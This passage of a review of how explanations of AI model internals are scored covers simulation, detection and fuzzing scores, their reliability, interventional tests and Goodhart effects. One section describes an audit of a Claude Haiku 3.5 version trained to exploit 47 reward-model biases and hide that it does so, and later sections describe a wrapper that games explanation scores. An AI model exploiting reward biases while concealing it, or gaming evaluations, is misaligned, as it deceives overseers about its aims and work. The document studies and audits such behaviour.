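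The comparison of 0.969 with 0.838 is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the rule is given n in advance. Chen therefore tried a rule that uses only the marks in a run and answers "yes" when a text has fewer marks than the text with the most marks in that run. It scored 0.905 on the original features. Chen found this rule after seeing the data, so the more convincing result is from 500 new features, where the rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On Gemma-2-2B there were only 27 runs, too few to tell whether the rule beat the language models. The marks are reconstructions, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, but the reconstructed procedure reproduced the stored order of the texts in all 2,030 runs Chen checked.

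The language models' scores could still reflect the explanations if the models didn't use the trace, even though a trivial rule scores higher. Chen tested whether they used it by rebuilding the texts with matched marks, which removed the trace. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, as the bound requires. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, fell by only 0.001. Gemma 3 27B, which stood in for a Gemini model that Google had retired, improved by 0.028.

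The position of the marks may have affected the retired model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted active texts about 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Texts with an off-centre peak may be harder to judge, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Llama accepted the same texts only about 4 points less often.

Swapping the explanations is the most direct test of whether a scorer uses them. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. On newly cut passages in which the peak could fall anywhere, Jev's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with another feature's explanation. On the detection test, the swap lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.803 to 0.504. Llama 3.1 8B also passed on the new passages, scoring 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with the wrong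 one. Good scorers evidently use the explanations, although a score of 0.84 on the stored runs isn't enough to establish this.

Chen did not show that any published ranking is wrong. Jev ranked 49 features in a similar order on the stored examples and on the new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732. A test planned in advance did not show that the position trace had changed the order, but this is weak evidence that the order was unaffected, because nobody knows whether the test could have detected such a change. When Chen added an artificial position trace to the data, Jev's scores rose but its ranking hardly changed, so the test had little change to detect.

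In one published comparison, a wider SAE scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than a narrower one. The counting rule favours the narrower SAE by about the same amount, so a scorer that counted marks would have reduced this gap, not created it.

### Repeating the evaluation

Even a scorer that reads every explanation carefully can give a different score the next time. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much explanation scores depend on choices that researchers often treat as details. They used roughly 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and varied one thing at a time:

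- Corpus: the collection of texts, which was the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- Draw: which 10 of a feature's 100 most activating texts the explainer received.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- Paraphrase: the wording of an explanation whose meaning stays the same.

For each of the four, they computed the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

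ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and about 0 if a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. Estimates near 0 can be slightly negative. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

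| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect on any score except fuzzing, while changing the texts had a very large effect on every score. For one Pythia feature, the five draws produced nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. Checking that the explanations agree is therefore not enough to show that their scores will agree.

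This matters most to anyone who uses a score to pick individual features. Two random selections of 10 features from 250 share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the top 10 features on one draw and the top 10 on another shared about that many or fewer.

A low ICC across corpora is partly to be expected, because a feature that responds to programming terms should have different scores on Wikipedia and on computer code. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues reported a related effect. A neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple idea in the top sentences from one dataset and a different idea in those from another. But simulation scores disagreed about the top ten features even between the Pile and C4, which contain similar kinds of text, so specialised features can't fully explain the low ICC.

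### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one type of SAE is better than another, so Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types and estimated how much of the variation in scores each choice accounted for. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. The type of SAE accounted for 15% for detection on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case. The four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did for every score and both models.

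These percentages may overstate the risk for comparisons of SAE types, which average over hundreds of features. If a draw raises some scores and lowers others at random, most of the noise cancels out in the average. This roughly happened for detection, where the averages on the five Pythia draws were between 0.61 and 0.63.

Simulation scores varied widely across the five draws, with averages of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With more than 200 features, independent noise should have moved these averages by only a few hundredths, so whatever changed between the draws must have affected many features at once. The way this study computed simulation scores may explain the instability. It prompted the scorer for one prediction per text, not one per token, so each correlation was probably computed from far fewer numbers than in the original method. Scores might vary less with token-by-token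 predictions, but someone using this version to compare two SAEs on a single draw could easily have mistaken variation between draws for a difference in quality.

The size of the difference between SAE types also depended on the score used. On Pythia, the average simulation scores of Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations, but their fuzzing scores differed by only 0.01.

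### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only reliability, as they acknowledge. A reliable score need not be valid. For example, scoring each feature by its position in the SAE's dictionary would give an ICC of 1 but would not measure interpretability.

Repeated runs also can't reveal a flaw that every run shares. Chen points out that if the software always puts more marks on inactive texts, this adds no variation between settings, so a study of variation can't detect it. To find such a flaw, researchers have to remove something, as Chen did with the explanations and Adebayo and colleagues did with the weights.

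Poor reliability limits validity. In the standard theory of measurement, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The highest reliability for fuzzing in the table is 0.35, so a fuzzing score with that reliability could have a correlation of at most 0.59 with human performance. But Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.77 between fuzzing and their own accuracy, which would require a reliability of at least 0.59.

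The two studies probably measured different things under the same name. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, fuzzing scores averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 across the Pythia corpora, where chance is 0.5. If nearly all the features score close to chance, their scores hardly differ, and the ICC will be low even if the noise is small. A version of fuzzing that separates good explanations from bad ones more widely may therefore be reliable, so the ICC has to be measured for each version.

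## Explanation scores tested by intervention and practical use

Even a reliable simulation score only measures how well an explanation predicts when a neuron or feature is active. To test more than this, researchers can change the part of the model that the explanation describes and check whether the output changes as expected. They can also give the explanation to someone with a task, such as finding a fault in the model, and measure whether it helps.

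### High-scoring explanations of neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew the 300 from the top 0.6% of explanations, the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

Huang and colleagues began by checking where the neurons were active. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the explanation. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted, and the explanations covered 50% of the passages that activated the neurons. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in a sentence about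 Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

An example from the paper shows how such explanations can score so well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five high-activation texts used for scoring all contain "2000", so the mistake can affect the score only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation would get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. In the test by Huang and colleagues, half the phrases would be "2001", so the neuron would be active on only 50% of the phrases.

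Coverage was only 50% partly because the test counted any activation above zero as active. OpenAI had said only that a high score meant the explanation accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The failure of 36% of the phrases that fit the explanations to activate the neurons at all is harder to excuse. Among these 300 explanations, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. All 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, so the score couldn't rank the best explanations, but this result doesn't show whether it could separate good ones from terrible ones.

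In the second test, Huang and colleagues intervened on the model. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead. They made such swaps on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. They swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones, because a concept may be spread over many neurons.

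On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their explanations and scores changed the answers about as often as swapping neurons chosen at random. Explanations that mentioned numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations followed the relevant words in the test sentences worked far better than either. That method had the advantage of using the test sentences, but its success shows that some groups of neurons carried the information and that the explanations mostly failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough.

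An explanation can be correct even if the swap fails. For example, a neuron described as responding to numbers might help the model compare dates but play no part in converting miles. The result mainly matters to someone who wants to edit the model, because a score of 0.8 was little help in identifying which neurons to change.

### Measures that disagree about the same autoencoder

The neurons of GPT-2 XL may have been poor units to explain, and SAE features were supposed to be better ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Some were intrinsic scores, such as a version of detection. Others tested practical uses of the features, such as whether suppressing some of them removes knowledge of dangerous biology from the model without removing knowledge of other subjects.

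One of the measures, absorption, detects a fault that an interpretability score can easily miss. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an SAE would need two active features to represent both "golden retriever" and "dog". Training penalises active features, so the SAE may instead learn a "golden retriever" feature that also represents "dog", and a "dog" feature that is inactive on golden retrievers. The explanation "dogs" would still predict most of the second feature's activity. But if someone switched that feature off to stop the model from recognising dogs, the model would still recognise golden retrievers.

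Whether two measures agree depends on how the SAEs differ. In the table, loss recovered is the share of the model's text-prediction ability that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. SCR is the bias-removal score that Chanin tested with planted features.

| Measure | Dictionary grows from 4,000 to 65,000 features | More features active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | improves | often worsens |
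| Loss recovered | improves | improves |
| Absorption | worsens for most types | improves |
| SCR | worsens for most types | sometimes best at a moderate number |

Interpretability and reconstruction scores both rise as the dictionary grows, but the features become worse at isolating a concept. Letting more features be active at once often moves the two scores in opposite directions. A researcher who compared only dictionary sizes might conclude that the two scores measure much the same thing.

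Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception. They reconstructed activations less well than several other types, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would have ruled them out, but they did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Their SCR also generally improved with size. Their SCR advantage did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

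When its measures disagree, the benchmark can't show which is right. SCR ranked SAEs the wrong way round in some of Chanin's tests, and a closely related measure favoured far more active features than SCR did. *SAEBench* therefore advises against combining the results into a single number.

### Do interpretable features steer better?

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to push the text towards a concept. This is a natural use for explanations, since someone who wants the text to mention cake more often will look for a feature labelled "cake". Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE types and six levels of sparsity, and tested 100 randomly chosen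 features from each SAE.

A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, as it is for a text that only repeats "cake".

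Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was stronger when few features were active at once.

| Active features per token | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 |
| about 80 | 0.35 |
| about 160 | 0.18 |
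| about 320 | 0.18 |
| about 520 | −0.22 |
| about 820 | −0.05 |

Each row has only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's correlation is clearly different from zero. The six correlations average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparsity affects both scores. However, researchers mostly use SAEs with fewer than 200 active features, and the correlation was positive throughout that range.

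Steering generally worked poorly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues then selected features without using the explanations, based on how much amplifying each feature changed the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. This more than doubled the average score on all three models. Some of the gain may come from the selection procedure, which tried several groups of features and kept whichever steered best.

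Wang and colleagues also conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the best steering features. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from selecting those features. Percentage gain doesn't measure how well the selected features steer. If two SAEs score 0.10 and 0.20 and both scores double, the gains are equal, but the second SAE still steers twice as well. The correlation shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help, but more interpretable SAEs may still steer better after selection.

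All these correlations compare averages for whole SAEs, so they can't show whether the better-explained of two features in the same SAE is also the better one to steer with. A user choosing between features would want to know this.

### Comparing with a simple alternative

A tool can also help with a task but not be worth using because a simpler method works as well. One such task is building a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect a property of the text. In *SAEBench*, probes that used one or a few SAE features easily beat the 0.65 accuracy of probes that used the same number of individual activation values.

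In practice, a probe doesn't have to be restricted to a few activation values. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE probes with stronger alternatives on many datasets, concentrating on difficult conditions where SAEs seemed most likely to help. It concluded that the advantages reported in earlier work were illusory. Some of its own early results had also favoured SAEs until it added proper baselines. Newer types of SAE did slightly better under ordinary conditions.

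This is evidence against using SAEs for that job, but only weak evidence against the features or their explanations. According to the study, even a perfect list of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. An ordinary probe can learn the right mixture of activations directly from labelled examples, and it doesn't need to be readable.

### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing a model for hidden aims seems a better use of explanations, since the auditor starts without labelled examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this task to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

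The audit examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Anthropic first trained it on data that included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models share 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor wins by discovering the common cause of the misbehavior, that the model learned about these biases and exploits them.

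In an earlier experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, using SAEs among other methods. In the new experiment, the auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the model, and different versions of the experiment also gave it an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports, using rules that two of the researchers had checked against their own verdicts on 22 reports.

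Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditing agent asked for a recipe, got chocolate in the answer, and found NLA explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of separate biases the auditors found.

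The SAE did not help in any version of the experiment. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained it on ordinary text without the invented documents, and earlier work had found that SAEs helped with this task only when their training data included those documents. The explanation "chocolate in recipes" may have been accurate, but it described a symptom when the task was to find the cause.

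The NLA may have mentioned the Oxford study because the study was stored in its weights, not because the activation represented it. Its text-writing half began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained the study, even though its later training data did not. The auditor would have won either way, so the win doesn't show which explanation is right. A second NLA, trained on a later layer, named individual biases but not reward models. This fits earlier findings about where the model represents the general idea, and is some evidence that the activation mattered. A more direct check would be to give the first NLA activations from a model that had never been trained on the documents and count how often it still mentioned them.

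Results also depended on how the auditor searched. Agents that could search only the first-stage training data did better than agents that could search all of it. Those with all the data tended to attribute the fault to the later stages and search there. Those with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and NLAs gave them no benefit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier study of the same model, raised the success rate from 13% to 42% by pooling the findings of many agents, without any new explanations. The two studies used different agents, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both show that a win rate depends on the auditor and its search method as well as the tool.

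### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs and SAEs on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining some code and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

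Each test question paired an edit with the claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the real change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A second AI model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The table gives the area under the ROC curve for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5.

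| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. Results were similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when Opus could make more or fewer tool calls. The Gemma NLA came from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who report that training raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A good reconstruction score evidently didn't guarantee explanations that help with this task.

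The tools did influence the predictors. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "no effect". This lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. The NLA's text made the causal link explicit for only three of 479 true claims. It usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess whether one caused the other.

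In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations were about famous streamers, which may have described the activation correctly, since xQc is one. But they led the predictor to conclude, wrongly, that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

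The design favours the predictor that only reads the conversation, because a capable reader can see the cause of each behaviour in the prompt and the question already names the suspected cause. In the audit, the crucial fact appeared nowhere in the conversation, so a tool that revealed it could add much more. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictors from changing the prompt or the model's activations, because they would then be running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This excludes steering and similar methods, where explanations may be most useful. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

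One defence of these tools is that they are better at suggesting causes than at judging causes someone else has suggested. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four odd behaviours that the NLA paper had explained, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, four cases are very few, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so the wording may have contained hints.

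## What happens when a score is optimised directly

Most of the tests so far graded explanations, groupings or topics that already existed. Researchers can also use a score to produce new ones. They may have a language model write a hundred explanations of one feature and keep the one that scores best, or train the model until its explanations score better. A score that compares existing explanations fairly well can do much worse when used this way.

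Selection alone opens a gap between score and quality. Suppose that both follow a standard normal distribution across the candidates (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and that their correlation is 0.3. This is about the correlation that Wang and colleagues found between an SAE's interpretability score and its usefulness for steering. Then

quality = 0.3 × score + a part unrelated to the score

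The best-scoring of 100 candidates has a score of about 2.5 on average. The part of its quality unrelated to the score averages zero, because nobody selected for it, so its average quality is 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75.

| Number of candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 |

Selection still helps here, since a random candidate would have an average quality of 0. But the winner's score is much higher than its quality, and about one winner in five is worse than the average candidate. Raising the correlation between score and quality helps more than adding candidates. With a correlation of 0.6, the highest-scoring of only ten candidates would have an average quality of 0.92.

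### Goodhart's law

The arithmetic assumes that score and quality are related in the same way for every candidate. Even then, the correlation falls to only about 0.10 among the top 1% of candidates by score, because their scores hardly differ, as with the 300 high-scoring neuron explanations that Huang and colleagues tested.

More seriously, a search can change what the candidates are like. A correlation describes the candidates used to measure it. If a rare kind of bad explanation scores very highly, an ordinary sample may contain too few examples to affect the correlation, but a search for high scores will tend to find them. Training is an especially strong search because it can produce candidates that no earlier method would have.

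This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The law describes a tendency that has exceptions, and training on a score sometimes improves what people care about.

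### Groupings that maximise a clustering score

Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022), in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, tested whether maximising a clustering score produces groupings similar to those supplied by experts. For each of 52 scores on each of 62 datasets, they searched for the grouping with the highest possible score, using the experts' number of groups, and compared it with the experts' grouping. Thirteen datasets had several expert groupings, so they compared each result with the closest one.

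There are too many possible groupings to check them all. Gagolewski and colleagues therefore collected about 100 starting points per dataset, including the results of many clustering algorithms, a few random groupings and the experts' groupings. From each starting point, the search repeatedly moved a single item to another group, choosing the move that gave the highest score. The search may have missed the true maximum, but because it also started from the experts' groupings, it moved away from them only when another grouping scored higher.

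The table gives the adjusted Rand index between the result and the experts' grouping, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last three rows show results from ordinary clustering algorithms for comparison.

| Score maximised, or algorithm | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Best nearest-neighbour version of the Dunn index | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Dunn | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| VRC | 0.49 | 0.48 |
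| Silhouette | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Silhouette, averaged over groups | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Genie | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| k-means | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The two versions of the silhouette use the same formula for each item. The usual version averages the results over all items, while the other averages within each group first and then across groups, so every group counts equally. This makes a large difference when the score is optimised, because two nearly identical outliers form a very tight and distant group, which counts as much in the second version as a group of a thousand. Optimising either the second version or Davies–Bouldin usually gave one or a few huge groups and some tiny ones.

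Optimising other scores produced different errors. On a dataset with two round clouds of points, VRC gave roughly the right groups, but the Dunn index split off outliers, and one of its variants gave two heavily overlapping groups. The Dunn index did give the right groups on a different dataset with two well-separated clouds.

The low figures also partly reflect the datasets, many of which contain rings, spirals or other shapes that a score for compact groups would misjudge even when choosing among finished groupings. This probably also explains why the Dunn index did better than the silhouette here, while the silhouette did better in the 2025 benchmark, where all the groups were round. The figure of 0.72 is the highest mean among the 30 nearest-neighbour versions that Gagolewski and colleagues tried, and the lowest was 0.27. They conclude that some of the standard scores may still be useful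 for choosing the number of groups, but that people should avoid using them as objectives.

### Topic models trained to be coherent

Topic-model researchers have done the equivalent experiment with training. Rahimi, Naacke and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics*, mention the criticism that work on neural topic models optimises automated scores at the expense of finding meaningful topics. Hoyle and colleagues asked in 2021 whether Goodhart's law applied to coherence. When they selected the highest-NPMI version of each model for their experiment, they had to exclude versions whose topics largely repeated one another, a known fault of neural models.

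In *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling*, Ding, Nallapati and Xiang (2018) trained a model called NTM-R for coherence, which they believed nobody had done before. NPMI is computed from word counts in a large archive, which makes it awkward to use in training, so they replaced it with the similarity between the embeddings of a topic's words. On 300 existing topics, this substitute agreed with human ratings about as well as NPMI did.

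On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups, the training raised NPMI from 0.18 to 0.28 without making the model worse at predicting documents. On *New York Times* articles, the substitute rose clearly but NPMI hardly moved. Ding and colleagues suspect names were responsible, because names made up about 58,000 of the vocabulary's 140,000 words. The substitute had worked well on existing topics but became a less reliable guide to NPMI once a model was trained on it. Ding and colleagues did not test whether people found the new topics any clearer.

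*Enhancing Topic Interpretability for Neural Topic Modeling through Topic-wise Contrastive Learning* (2024) did include such a test. Its model, ContraTopic, trains the Embedded Topic Model with an added reward for high NPMI between words in the same topic and low NPMI between words in different topics. Twenty people with computer science backgrounds did word intrusion on 30 topics from each of ten models trained on the 20 Newsgroups dataset. Random guessing would find the intruder one time in six.

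| Model | Trained for coherence | Share of intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| ContraTopic | yes | 0.80 |
| Embedded Topic Model | no | 0.58 |
| VTMRL | yes | 0.46 |
| LDA | no | 0.34 |
| NTM-R | yes | 0.29 |

The comparison between ContraTopic and the Embedded Topic Model is the most informative because they differ mainly in ContraTopic's added training for coherence. Human performance rose along with the score, so optimising coherence does not always backfire. The other two coherence-trained models did poorly, but the test didn't include versions of them without that training, so it doesn't show whether the training helped or hurt.

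The gain may be partly due to the task. ContraTopic's training pushes different topics apart, and the intruders came from other topics, which should have made the intruders easier to spot. The human test also used only one of the three datasets, and some of the highest-scoring topics on the other two look much less readable. One topic from Yahoo Answers questions, with an NPMI of 0.57, was "wcs aeropostale servlet jsp fid asp abercrombie pacsun", which mixes clothing brands with what seem to be pieces of web addresses.

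As the weight on the new training goal increased, coherence kept rising, but diversity rose at first and then fell, possibly because the model was producing the same coherent topic several times. Repeated topics can score well even in a model that was not trained on NPMI. On 20 Newsgroups, the three highest-scoring topics from one such model, CLNTM, were all versions of "chastity cadre geb shameful intellect skepticism surrender", each with an NPMI of 0.68. The words apparently come from a signature at the foot of one frequent contributor's messages.

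### Near-perfect scores with the same explanations

The clearest demonstration for explanations of AI models is from 2023, when Hsia and colleagues raised both erasure scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, without improving the explanations. They put a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. The wrapper includes a second network that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has had those words removed.

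If the text is complete, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier, so the prediction and the highlighted words stay the same. If the text contains only the highlighted words, the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 in the predicted answer. If those words are missing, it returns a confidence of 0. In the earlier film review example, where the original confidence was 0.7, this raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible value.

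The table gives the results on a dataset of film reviews. The sum of the two scores can't exceed 1. Attention, Integrated Gradients and LIME are common ways of choosing which words to highlight.

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum of both scores, original | Sum of both scores, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
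| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the wrapper, randomly highlighted words scored higher than any of the three real methods did without it. The wrapper did not change the classifier's accuracy on complete reviews.

This was possible because the scores depend on how the model treats altered texts, which no user would give it. Its behaviour on those texts can change completely without affecting the decisions being explained. Altered texts are also easy to recognise. On the film reviews, the second network identified the type of text correctly 85% to 94% of the time.

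Hsia and colleagues respond to the objection that the wrapper is a deliberate cheat. They argue that a benchmark exists to encourage people to raise their scores, so raising them on a good benchmark should require real progress. They showed that the scores would reward this trick, but not that ordinary training would discover it.

Training a model on altered texts does not solve the problem by itself. EVAL-X, another test of explanations, uses a separate model trained on texts with randomly deleted words. This model tries to name the correct answer from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of the classifier's answer in the training data. This selection used nothing from the classifier except its final answer, so the words can't show how the classifier reached it. The EVAL-X model was still right 84% of the time, compared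 with 92.5% for the classifier on complete reviews.

### A leaderboard that lost its meaning

A score can lose its value even when nobody cheats. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied a public ranking of systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer. The ranking's score is not intrinsic, because it compares the answers and selected sentences with annotators' choices, but developers can optimise for it just as they can for an intrinsic score.

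Schuff and colleagues obtained the output of ten real systems and had five people rate each one on 25 questions, including whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. They calculated the correlation between the score and the ratings for the systems submitted within each twelve-month period. The correlation fell from moderately positive in the early periods to weak and sometimes negative in the later ones.

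Goodhart's law predicts this, but the ten systems were divided among several periods, so each correlation is based on very few of them. The later systems may also have had similar scores, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had optimised for the score. The study shows that a validated score can stop being valid over time, as happened with topic coherence, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

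### How an explainer could gain score without insight

An automated explainer optimised for a score can raise that score in several ways without describing a feature any better. Researchers have observed some of these, but others are only predictions based on how the scores work.

The simplest way to optimise a score directly is to write many drafts and keep the one that scores highest. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the five near-identical explanations of one feature had very different simulation scores, so this method would select an explanation that scored 0.73 but was no better than the others. The study measured this variation but not how much an explainer gains by exploiting it.

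An overly broad explanation can score well when the inactive texts are too easy to rule out. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one case, a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still earned a high simulation score.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, predicts that explainers selected for their scores will increasingly produce such labels. The supporting data come from 722 features labelled by human experts, who gave 101 of them the label "plural nouns". The data show that short labels often fail to tell features apart, but they don't show that optimisation makes this worse, because the experts were not trying to maximise a score. Also, when the inactive texts are easy, a broad label can score as well as a precise one, but no better.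 Selection could still favour broad labels if scorers handle qualifications badly, as seemed to happen with the expert explanations that Parkhamchuk and Payne tested.

When a test compares an explanation with a known answer, a model can do better by recalling published findings. Haklay and colleagues observed that Claude could recite much of a famous circuit without running an experiment, but they did not determine how much this improved its results.

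Chen documented cues in the test items, finding that a rule that counts marks could outscore language models that read the explanations. Chen also trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored examples without explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations. An explainer could exploit the same cue by writing "active on the middle word of the passage" for every feature. If the scorer followed this literally, the average correlation on those examples would be about 0.73. Nobody has reported an explainer using this strategy.

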